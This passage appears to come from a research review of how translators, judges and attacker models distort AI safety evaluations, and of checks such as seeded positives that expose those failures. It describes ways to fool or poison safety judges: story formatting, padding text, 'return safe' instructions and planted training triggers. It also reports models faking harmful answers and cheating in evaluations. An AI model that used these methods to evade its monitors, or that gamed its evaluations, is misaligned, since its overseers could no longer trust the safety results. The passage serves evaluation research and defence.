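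Using a judge model didn't remove the need for translation. In six of seven low-resource languages, Llama 3.1 8B detected toxicity more accurately in translated text than in the originals. A newer judge would probably read the originals better, but an evaluator would have to test that in each language.

Replacing a general language model with a translation-only model would prevent most refusals, because translation-only models aren't trained to decline requests. However, NLLB, a translation-only model, wasn't part of the best combination in any of the 17 languages, while GPT-4o was in nine. Fine-tuning a general model for translation, as Bell and colleagues did, may be a better compromise in languages with plenty of training data.

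These findings all concern toxic comments, which are often short and depend on a few offensive words. Instructions for a crime may keep their meaning better in a mediocre translation, so the AUC figures may not apply to them.

### Attackers that decline to attack

Safety training can also make an attacker model refuse to write attacks. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack. If a harness counts these refusals as failed attacks, the target model gets credit for resisting prompts it never received.

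Refusals by the attacker model can greatly reduce the measured success rate. If each attack independently has a 10% chance of working, at least one of ten attacks will succeed 65% of the time. If the attacker model refuses on 85% of its turns and the harness still counts all ten, the measured rate falls to 14%, even though the target model is no safer.

Owiredu-Ashley fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write attacks without refusing, then ran 15 conversations of up to ten turns with three target models. The attacker still refused three times, all in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks succeeded in one of Gemini's five conversations. Losing three turns out of about 40 may have made no difference, especially since most successful attacks in the study worked on the first turn. But one more success would have doubled the attack success rate against Gemini, so the results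 don't rule out an effect. Owiredu-Ashley could identify the problem because the harness recorded each refusal separately.

An attacker can also fail without refusing. During development, the fine-tuned attackers sometimes drifted from their assigned goal in long conversations. Drift is harder to detect than a refusal because the harness records a normal prompt and answer. The target model looks safe because the attacker has stopped asking for anything harmful.

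### Checks and summaries that remove harmful material

A helper that checks test prompts can remove a subject from the test before the target model sees it. Zhou and colleagues used Claude Haiku 5.5 to check whether each prompt kept its harmful intent after partial translation. Haiku returned an empty reply for 117 of 2,205 prompts, and 105 of those came from 14 chemical or biological requests. Of the 17 such requests at that stage, only three remained in the final set.

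Zhou and colleagues don't say what caused the empty replies. The pattern suggests a refusal or a provider's filter. Translation can't be the whole explanation, because 15 of the empty replies were for prompts entirely in English. The researchers disclosed the loss and reported how many requests of each kind remained. Given only the final total of 190 harmful requests, a reader might have assumed the results applied to chemical and biological weapons.

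A summariser model with safety training could also remove evidence, either by describing an agent's harmful action vaguely or by refusing to summarise the transcript. None of the studies in this section tested summarisers, so their refusal rates are at best a rough guide to how summarisers behave. Omissions would also be harder to detect in a summary than in a translation, because an unusually short translation is a warning sign but a summary is supposed to be short. Only someone who reads the full transcript can tell whether the summary left out the harmful step.

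## How often are judges wrong when nobody is trying to fool them?

A judge can give the wrong verdict even when the translation is accurate and nobody has tampered with the text. Much of the multilingual evidence comes from the joint exercise by government AI safety institutes that Vij and colleagues reported in January 2026. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), which anyone can download. The prompts, over 6,000 of them newly translated, covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Both the judge and the institutes' annotators decided whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal.

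### Disagreement in ten languages

The judge and the human annotators disagreed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. They disagreed in at most 5% of cases in Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay.

These rates are a poor guide to how much harm the judge missed, because they seem to include disagreements about refusals. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a response was acceptable, yet the overall disagreement was 8.3%. The rates also can't be compared fairly across languages. Jailbreak prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English language tested with them, but the Cantonese and Farsi tests didn't include any jailbreak prompts.

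The Japanese institute published a full breakdown for 400 of its prompts, which gives a clearer picture.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 400 | 400 |
| Unacceptable to the annotators | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable to the annotators, but passed by the judge | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable to the annotators, but failed by the judge | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement on acceptability | 90% | 95% |

The judge missed 59 of the 111 harmful responses, or 53%. Its agreement with the annotators still looks high because most responses were harmless and the judge correctly labeled all of those. An evaluator who relied on the judge alone would have reported harm rates of 10% and 3% for the two models, instead of the 20% and 7.5% that the annotators found.

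The absence of false alarms is suspicious. If the judge had wrongly flagged even 2% of the 689 acceptable responses, there would have been about 14 false alarms. The judge may have been that cautious about flagging. But the annotators could see its verdicts while they worked, and they may have accepted some that they would otherwise have rejected. If so, they probably also accepted some of its wrong passes, and the true number of misses is higher than 59.

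### Warnings followed by harmful content

The most common source of disagreement was responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content anyway. In one example, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The target model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge passed the response, describing it as factual and noting the warning, but the annotator thought the tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

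The judge also made more obvious mistakes. In a French test, the target model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It declined to reveal the password, then added that the password was not "Delta012". The judge passed the response, and its explanation mentioned only the refusal.

Unclear instructions probably caused some of the disagreement over warnings. The Cantonese annotator described a response that included a warning but also gave useful details for making fake videos of a public figure. The response was acceptable under the annotation guidelines, but the annotator thought the rule was questionable.

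A clearer rule may solve much of the problem. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) describes a judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose instructions state that a disclaimer doesn't excuse usable harmful content. One of the researchers labeled 624 responses without seeing the judge's labels. The judge missed 3 of the 366 responses the researcher labeled harmful (0.8%) and wrongly flagged 6 of the 258 labeled safe (2.3%). These error rates may be somewhat low because the researcher belonged to the team that wrote the judge's instructions, and another evaluator might label some responses differently.

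The institutes' judge was also bad at recognising refusals. In the Japanese breakdown, it found 67 of one model's 152 refusals and 150 of the other's 224. In Farsi, it missed even explicit refusals unless they came at the start of the response. These errors would make a published refusal rate far too low, but they don't hide harm.

### Translation problems and limits of the exercise

Some prompts changed meaning in translation. One English prompt was a request for the target model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy". Another Malay prompt was a request to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish, but the translator had changed it to "Helo", so the target model refused on the grounds that this isn't an English word. The Telugu prompts that began in Japanese were translated from an English version, so any mistake in that version carried over.

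A prompt can be translated accurately and still be a bad test. One prompt asked for copyrighted text by T. S. Eliot, but the Cantonese annotator applied Canadian law, under which Eliot's work is out of copyright. The institutes recommend adapting prompts to each language and culture instead of translating them literally.

The judge often had to read responses in a different language from the prompt. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so the 15.0% disagreement in Telugu is a weaker measure of how well the judge reads Telugu than it seems.

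The institutes ran each test once per language, after some repeat runs in English, Japanese and Mandarin gave consistent results. Most languages had few annotators, and Telugu and Farsi had one each. The tests are also older than their publication date suggests, since a first summary appeared in February 2025. In that summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that the automated results looked fairly similar across languages until people reviewed them.

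### Near-random accuracy on flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results for judges that assess jailbreak attacks. Schwinn and colleagues tried 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, on four target models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used five methods, including asking directly, adding strings of characters chosen by an optimisation program, and having an attacker model revise the prompt. A judge called StrongREJECT scored the responses. People then rated 6,642 of the responses it flagged on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful.

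The paper gives the total as 6,442 in one place, but the two batches of labels (2,370 and 4,272) add up to 6,642. It also counts 1,437 responses as harmful and calls this 78%, when it is 22%. The 78% can't be right, because the paper reports fewer responses at each step up the scale, so the top three of five steps can hold at most 60%. About four in five of the flagged responses were therefore false alarms.

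Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. Moving the threshold for a harmful verdict wouldn't have helped much. For one judge, JailJudge, the AUC on responses from Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, and guessing would give 0.5.

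The paper attributes the low accuracy to three ways in which the responses differ from the text on which developers train and check their judges:

- **Attack.** An attack can make the target model produce garbled or unusual text that doesn't look like an ordinary harmful answer.
- **Target model.** Each model has its own style, and a judge that works on one model's answers may fail on another's.
- **Type of content.** Explicit violence is easier to recognise than subtle propaganda. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) similarly found judges better at identifying violence than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance.

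These differences interact, so an evaluator can't measure each one separately and add up the effects. With direct requests, HarmBench's classifier was right as little as 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's responses but up to 58% on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's.

The title's "coin flip" applies only to responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged. A judge that agreed with StrongREJECT on all of them would score 50% on the balanced sample, however well it judged other responses. The selection also removed the obvious refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge. A judge that was correct on 55% of 100 flagged responses and 98% of 900 others would have an overall accuracy of 94%.

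Other researchers get similar results when they check a judge on a broader sample. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses. Llama Guard 3 was also one of the four judges that did badly in Schwinn and colleagues' tests.

The paper introduces two new datasets. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which the judges did best, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. An evaluator who used it would get more accurate judgments but would no longer be testing the kinds of harm that judges find hard. JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses that at most one of the four judges labelled correctly. The judges tended to get the same responses wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% when the other three were all wrong.

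### How repeated attempts collect false alarms

Best-of-N is an attack that sends many slightly altered versions of a request, up to 10,000 in this study, and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. Evaluators usually count the attack as successful if the judge flags any response. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N harmless responses is

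1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If a judge wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% for 100 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 10,000. With 10,000 attempts per request, a target model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on nearly every request. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

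They recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request before counting it as a success. If 22% of flagged responses are actually harmful, one flag is weak evidence, but the chance that at least one of ten flagged responses is harmful is about 92%. This again assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge misreads a request in the same way every time, ten flags are hardly better than one, and somebody has to read the responses.

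### Why one study finds missed harm and the other false alarms

The same judge could produce both results. Suppose a judge misses 40% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones, and that 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful. It flags 87 responses, of which 60 are harmful and 27 are safe. Annotators who read all 1,000 will find 40 misses and 27 false alarms, and conclude that the judge understates harm. If they read only the 87 flagged responses, they will find the 27 false alarms but none of the misses.

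The institutes' annotators read responses the judge had passed, while annotators in Schwinn and colleagues' study read only flagged ones. Best-of-N widens the gap further because each extra attempt is another chance for a false alarm.

The judges also differ in whether they tend to overstate harm or miss it. In the check on 97 responses, all five of Llama Guard 3's errors overstated harm, while another judge, ShieldGemma, missed 10 responses that the raters considered harmful. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its judges tended to label safe responses unsafe. Its results exclude one of the twelve attacks because of a limitation in the automated evaluation.

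An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge will err on the side of caution because it did so in someone else's test. The institutes' finding is more worrying for anyone deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. False alarms matter more to researchers who want to know which attack works best.

### Larger and newer judges

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight judges label the same responses to jailbreak prompts as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The table shows the share of responses each judge labelled as compliance, out of 900 from each of two target models. The last row is an estimate from human labels on about 90 to 100 responses per model.

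| Judge | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |
| People | 27.1% | 28.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of 900 responses from Gemma as compliance, but its labels still matched Gemini 2.5 Flash's on 78% of them because most were clear refusals. It labelled most of the harmful responses as evasions. The instructions define an evasion as a reply that deflects into fiction, an educational overview or disclaimers without harmful detail, and they require the judge to put substance over form. The small judges apparently based their labels on the fictional or educational style instead of the harmful detail. This resembles the institutes' problem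 with warnings, and it suggests that a well-worded rule helps only if the judge is good enough to apply it.

Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since gpt-oss-20b found slightly more compliance than the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Both models reason before they answer, whereas the small judges gave a one-word label. Bin Safi didn't test whether this caused the differences. Even without the three smallest judges, the highest rate was two to three times the lowest. The human estimates are too uncertain to show which of the better judges was right. For Gemma, random error alone could move the estimate by about 15 points either way.

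Newer models may share the weaknesses of cheaper ones. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns only a probability of harm. On a public set of human-labelled responses, Jev confidently rated 30 of the 267 harmful ones as safe and never confidently flagged a safe one. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30. If the two judges' errors were independent, they would have shared about three misses.

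They also trained a target model with Jev's score as the reward and had people label 200 of its responses. Jev had confidently passed ten that the final human labels marked as harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of the ten. The two annotators had not agreed that any of the ten was harmful, so these may be borderline cases. Among the harmless responses that Jev was unsure about, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly flagged 26%, compared with 58% for the older GPT-4o mini.

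### The same answer in different languages

A reliable judge should give the same verdict on an answer whichever language it is in. Fu and Liu (2025) tested this in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* with five judges, 25 languages and five tasks, including summarising and mathematics. Every answer was a correct reference answer, so a perfect judge would have accepted them all.

They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often verdicts match with how often they would match by chance:

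κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The average was about 0.3, and the paper concludes that such judges aren't yet reliable across languages.

However, kappa can be misleading when nearly all the verdicts are the same. On one task, GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of the answers and had a kappa of only 0.14, yet the formula implies that its verdicts on the same answer in two languages matched 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, on a task where it accepted 66% of the answers, but its verdicts on that task matched only 79% of the time.

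When Llama 3.3 70B judged mathematics answers in Telugu and in English, its verdicts on the two versions matched barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.002). Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, though asking GPT-4o to explain its verdicts helped a little.

Fu and Liu tested judges on general correctness, not safety. All the answers were correct, so they couldn't tell whether judges accept wrong answers more readily in some languages, which would be a closer parallel to missing harm. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out that a judge can also be consistently wrong.

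Recent safety tests that compare judges with people are more encouraging. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a person who couldn't see its labels agreed with a kappa of 0.86 on 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports 0.81 to 0.84 between a judge and native speakers in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. A global evaluation would include many languages that training data covers less well than these.

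### When people disagree

All these error rates are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but people disagree about harm too. In the institutes' exercise, the four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw a response again, occasionally because of what the judge had written.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared two annotators and a Gemini judge on the same responses. The first annotator marked 161 as harmful, the second marked 103, and the judge marked 163. The judge agreed with the first annotator 95.4% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. Measured against the first annotator's labels, the second annotator missed at least 36% of the harmful responses. A judge's miss rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how a second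 person did on the same responses.

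## Can a judge be deliberately misled?

Judges make many more mistakes when someone alters the text to fool them. Eiras and colleagues tried several kinds of change on four safety judges, and their harmless additions led WildGuard to pass every harmful answer. Some of the changes hid harm even though they were not meant to deceive.

### The same answers in a different form

The test used 100 responses, 50 harmful and 50 safe, from a public set in which three people had labelled each response. A language model rewrote them as bullet lists, news reports and stories, keeping the content. A person who labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time, so the harm was still clear to a human reader. In a separate test, the researchers kept the original wording and added harmless text. The table shows the share of harmful responses each judge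 missed.

| Judge | Original | Bullet list | News report | Story | Text added after | Text added before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 28% | 90% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 8% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Rewriting the responses as stories made HarmBench's classifier miss 12 more of the 50 harmful ones (24 percentage points). It also wrongly flagged fewer of the safe ones, 14% instead of 22%. With these error rates, if 10% of a target model's responses were harmful, the classifier would flag 28.6% of all its responses in the original style but only 19.0% if it wrote stories, even though the model would be no safer. Most of that drop would come from fewer false alarms, and the rest from missed harmful responses.

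LLaMA Guard 3 was the most robust to changes of style, and HarmBench's classifier was the most robust to added text. But when the researchers lengthened the added text to at least 8,000 characters, HarmBench's classifier missed 94% of the harmful responses. One judge's results are also a poor guide to another's, since adding text after the response greatly reduced WildGuard's accuracy but improved ShieldGemma's.

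None of these changes required access to a judge's weights or instructions, only control over the target model's output.

Instructions to return a safe verdict had little effect on the four safety judges but a large effect on Selene Mini, a general-purpose judge with 8 billion parameters. Its miss rate rose from 6% to 90%, but it also flagged 90% of the safe responses. An instruction to pass everything shouldn't cause false alarms, so it seems to have disrupted the judge's ability to classify responses instead of simply making it return safe verdicts.

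In tests on 596 human-labelled responses, Gao also found general models easier to mislead than a specialised judge. Three small general models caught only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful responses when these were unaltered. Gao then added harmless framing around the responses that each judge had caught. At least one kind of framing reversed 57% to 100% of the general models' verdicts, compared with 3% for HarmBench's classifier. The 100% figure comes from the weakest judge, which had caught only 16 responses.

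Much of the effect came from responses that seemed to open with a refusal. The government institutes' judge had similar trouble with opening warnings. Two people checked 80 of the altered responses and, after settling their disagreements, found that all 80 were still harmful. In two cases, the apparent refusal had at first misled one of them.

HarmBench's classifier did much worse against an attacker with access to its weights. An optimisation program using little computing power found additions that reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts. Anyone can download this classifier, so an evaluator who uses it should assume that others can practise attacks on it. Gao's data may also make the classifier look better than it is, because they come from the set its developers used to check it.

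### Prompts, models and defences

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, made a wider comparison of 12 judges, 15 kinds of attack and 7 defences. The judges scored the quality of answers in eight tasks, such as translation, programming and mathematics. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites this study as evidence that attacks can make judges pass all harmful outputs, but none of the eight tasks was about harm.

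An attack counted as successful if the judge's score rose by more than any real improvement in the answer could explain. By this standard, the strongest attack on translation scores succeeded 90% to 100% of the time against five judges. The standard is lenient because even a small rise counts, whereas an attack on a safety judge has to change the verdict from harmful to safe. When the judges compared the altered answer with a good reference answer instead of scoring it alone, they failed to choose the reference 3% to 72% of the time. Safety judges usually have no reference answer.

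The wording of the judge's instructions greatly affected how often attacks succeeded, but no single wording was best for every judge model. Against Llama 3.1 8B, one attack succeeded 73% of the time with a prompt template from Google and never with a template called Arena-Hard. Against Mistral 7B, the same attack succeeded 49% of the time with Google's template and 96% with Arena-Hard.

Li and colleagues then used a search program to assemble a more robust prompt from parts of existing ones. Attacks against it had the lowest average success rate, or tied for the lowest, with three of four judges. The exception was Openchat 3.5, the judge the program had used to tune the prompt. The paper's results table shows two existing templates doing better there, though its text says the opposite.

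The choice of judge model mattered less. Seven attacks had an average success rate of 69% against JudgeLM-13B, a model fine-tuned for judging, 71% against GPT-4o, and 75% against the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. However, the attacks raised the scores DeepSeek-R1 gave by much more than those GPT-4o gave.

Of the defences that alter what the judge reads, splitting the text into unusual fragments worked best. With Openchat 3.5, this cut the attacks' average success rate from 60% to 17%, but the strongest attack still worked every time. Splitting can also make a judge less accurate on ordinary answers. Three defences that changed the prompt, such as by marking off the answer or repeating the task, left the success rate at 61% to 63%.

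That seems to contradict Qin and colleagues' finding that a careful prompt almost completely protected a model judging reviews. But their attacks all tried to make the model output a fixed phrase, which is easy to recognise as off-task. An attack that only has to raise a score can work while the model is still judging. Their best result also came from a larger and newer model.

Two defences that filtered for improbable text detected altered answers about as well as guessing. A language model asked to spot manipulation caught 65% of the altered answers, but it also flagged about a third of the unaltered ones. If 50 of 1,000 responses were altered, it would catch about 32 and wrongly flag more than 300 others. Reading the roughly 350 flagged responses would be easier than reading all 1,000, but reviewers would never see about 18 of the altered ones.

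Li and colleagues also tested a commercial judge on Alibaba's PAI platform. It resisted the individual attacks, but a combination of two changed its scores. They reported the weakness to the company.

### Answers that only sound harmful

A target model can also cause the opposite error by giving an answer that sounds harmful but is deliberately useless. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) found that some leading models prefer this to refusing. The researchers told each model that it couldn't be honest, helpful and harmless all at once when answering a harmful request, and had it choose which to give up. Some gave up honesty. The preference varied even within model families, and the researchers found no clear cause.

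In a test of the judges, models instructed to write convincing but flawed answers fooled every judge tested that reads only the target model's output. More capable models wrote better fakes. A judge can recognise the tone and layout of a dangerous recipe, but it would need expertise in chemistry to notice that one step has been changed so that the recipe fails.

Suppose a target model answers 1,000 harmful requests with 20 sets of working instructions, 80 fakes and 900 refusals. A judge that counts the fakes as working instructions gives an attack success rate of 10%, although only 2% of the answers are usable. If the developer trains the model to refuse instead of faking, the score falls to 2% with no change in real danger. If a later version instead replaces the 80 fakes with working instructions, the score stays at 10% while the number of usable answers rises from 20 to 100.

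A judge that labels a deliberate fake as harmful is wrong, whether the evaluator is measuring willingness to help or looking for instructions that would work. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the human labellers counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions would fail in practice. This is a reasonable way to measure willingness to help with a crime, but a model that deliberately fakes an answer only appears willing. Labellers who can't tell the fake from an honest attempt will therefore make the same mistake as the judge.

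Panfilov and colleagues reliably detected the fakes with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Outside evaluators often can't use this method because they see only the model's answers.

Believable fakes can also mislead an attacker. Some automated attacks use a judge's score to decide which prompt to try next. If the judge gives fakes high scores, the search settles on prompts that produce them. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of this research, treats this use of a judge separately from attacks on the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found a similar problem with ordinary false alarms. People did not rate the answers from several automated attacks as more harmful when the attacks ran for longer. One of these attacks used a judge's feedback directly, so it could improve its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

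### Judges corrupted in training

Someone who can poison a judge's training data can plant a new weakness instead of finding an existing one. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger in 10% of the examples they used to fine-tune Mistral 7B to rate answers from 1 to 5. They also trained the model under evaluation to write the trigger in every answer, so the attack doesn't depend on the trigger happening to turn up in the text, as it does with a poisoned translator.

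The table shows how much the effect depended on the attacker's control over the judge's training data. The trigger was a rare string of letters.

| What the attacker controlled | Average score from a clean judge | Average score from the poisoned judge | Answers given top marks by the poisoned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1% |
| Text and ratings | 1.4 | 3.0 | 25% |
| Text, ratings and choice of examples | 1.5 | 4.9 | 94% |

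The first row represents someone who plants text on the web and hopes a developer collects it. This had a modest effect with the rare string and none with less conspicuous triggers based on writing style or grammar. The second row represents a dishonest annotator, who got top marks 85% of the time with a trigger based on style. The last row represents someone who trains the judge and offers it for download. With that much control, poisoning 1% of the data, or about 1,000 examples, was enough to get top marks 81% of the time.

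Tong and colleagues measured the judge's ordinary accuracy by how often it gave the same score as GPT-4o mini. It did so 42.5% of the time before poisoning and 45% after the most successful attack. This suggests that the attack would be hard to notice, but the judge was too inaccurate before poisoning for the comparison to be strong evidence.

A test on a small Llama safety classifier is better evidence. Poisoning left its accuracy on ordinary prompts at 92.7% but raised the share of attacks that got a toxic prompt labelled as safe from 45% to 83% (89% in the paper's abstract). An evaluator who checked only the accuracy would have found nothing wrong. The classifier judged users' prompts, though, and the study didn't test poisoned judges on harmful responses.

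The best defence was to average the poisoned judge's weights with those of another judge fine-tuned from the same model. This cut the rate of top marks from 94% to zero and slightly improved ordinary accuracy, even though the researchers had poisoned both judges. They tested this defence on the rare-string trigger, so it may work less well against subtler triggers. It also requires the judge's weights, which users of a commercial service don't have.

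The attack requires someone who can influence both the judge and the target model. A single company may be able to do this, since Meta makes both LLaMA Guard and the Llama models, and Google makes both ShieldGemma and Gemma. There is no evidence that either company has tampered with a judge.

### Judges from the target model's family

A judge may favour models from its own family even if no one has tampered with it. This bias is hard to measure because the answers it prefers may actually be better.

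Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, dealt with this by comparing different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers. Judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, and no judge assessed its own writing. If P(j, f) is the average support that judge j gives to answers from family f, then the favouritism towards that family is

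P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the judges from other families

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support on average, and the other judges gave them 54.4%, so the favouritism was 7.6 percentage points. It was also 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families is simpler but misleading. It gave 16 points for Qwen and slightly less than zero for Yi, mostly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

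Adjusting for human opinions of the answers didn't reduce the judges' favouritism towards their own model family. Familiarity seems to explain part of it, because text from their own family was more predictable to the judges, and adjusting for predictability cut the measured effect by 61%. The order of the answers was a bigger problem than favouritism, since swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55% of comparisons.

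Other studies also find that favouritism is common, though some judges don't show it. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to models from their own families, after adjusting for quality. However, weaker Claude models showed almost no bias towards their own answers, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. *UDA* (2025) reports that judges' bias on one set of questions ranged from −38% (against their own answers) to +90% (in favour of them). *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text. It found favouritism in nine of twelve pairings between different Qwen-based models, but little bias by GPT-4o towards itself.

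*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding which model wrote an answer removed only about 8% of judges' preference for their own medical answers. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family, but that calculation included the judges' own answers, so it can't show whether they favour other models in the family.

These studies all measured judgements of quality, and a judge that rates an answer's style highly won't necessarily label it safe. Bin Safi's comparison of eight judges concerned safety and shows no obvious favouritism. The Qwen judge labelled slightly more of the Qwen model's responses as compliance than of the Gemma model's, but so did every other judge, including the Gemma judge. The comparison could easily have missed a small effect, because it had only two target models and the Gemma judge labelled almost nothing as compliance.

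Even if favouritism does affect safety verdicts, it is probably a much smaller problem than deliberate manipulation. Awuni and colleagues found an average favouritism of 6.7 points. Lowering the judge's catch rate by that amount in the earlier worked example would reduce the reported rate from 8.6% to 8.1%. Favouritism would matter more in a ranking of similar models if the judge belonged to the same family as one of them.

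### Who does the tuning?

In most of these experiments, a person altered the text, either by hand or with a program. Someone with a copy of the judge can try thousands of versions and keep one that passes. A target model in an ordinary evaluation doesn't get that feedback from the judge.

As with translators, training could do some of this tuning without anyone intending it. HarmBench's classifier missed harmful responses three times as often when they were stories, so a model rewarded for passing that classifier might learn to write harmful responses as stories.

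Lee, Moon and colleagues came closest to testing whether a judge can be deliberately misled when they trained a target model against the judge Jev. But Jev had also passed harmful responses from models not trained against it, so their results don't show that the target model had learned to exploit the judge.

A model could also mislead a judge without being told to. The closest evidence comes from Panfilov and colleagues, who found that some models chose to fake harmful answers when given the option. But these models fake answers to avoid helping the user, and any effect on a judge is incidental. The fakes that fooled the judges also came from models following instructions, so the study doesn't show how often models produce them unprompted in a normal safety test.

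Models sometimes try to get a good result in ways the evaluator didn't intend. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which involved the evaluation group METR, concluded that OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer worked. That incident concerned the systems around the evaluation more than how a judge reads an answer.

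## Which checks would reveal a faulty or manipulated helper model?

An evaluator can test whether helper models let harmful answers go undetected by running responses known to be harmful, called seeded positives, through the harness. Other checks compare translators or judges with each other, or have people read the responses the judge passed. The checks catch different failures, and researchers have measured some checks much better than others.

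### Seeding the harness with known answers

An evaluator can test the translator and judge together by having a native speaker prepare harmful answers in, for example, Japanese, and running them through the harness as if the target model had written them. If the translator and judge catch all 29 of 29 answers, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that they catch more than 90% of such answers, because at a 90% catch rate the chance of catching all 29 would be only 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. Showing a rate above 95% takes 59 answers with no misses, and above 99% takes 299.

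Each language needs its own 29 test cases. With six in each of five languages, a perfect score in one language would only show that the harness catches more than 61% of such cases in that language.

Even a good harness is likely to miss at least one harmful answer. One that catches 98% of them has a 56% chance of catching all 29 in one language and a 5% chance of doing so in all five. Catching 27 of 29 supports a claimed catch rate of only about 80%. An evaluator who wants to allow one miss and still claim 90% needs 46 seeded positives and must choose that number in advance, because adding 17 more after a miss would lower the confidence to about 93%. Serious problems are still easy to expose. The harness in the earlier example, which reports 8.6% when the true rate is 10%, would have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of catching all 29.

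These figures apply only to answers like the seeded ones. Suppose someone has poisoned the translator so that it softens any answer that names a certain chemical. If no seeded positive names it, the translator will handle all 29 correctly, and it would handle 2,900 correctly too. Even if the evaluator draws the 29 at random from real harmful answers, and 5% of those name the chemical, there is a 23% chance that none of the 29 does. An artificial trigger would be worse, because if the target model wrote one in all its harmful answers, the harness could catch every seeded positive and still miss all of the target model's harmful answers.

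An evaluator can reduce this risk by putting names and phrases from the test prompts into the seeded positives, and by including harmful answers that the target model gave in earlier tests. Keeping the seeded positives private also helps, because an attacker who has read them can choose a trigger they don't contain.

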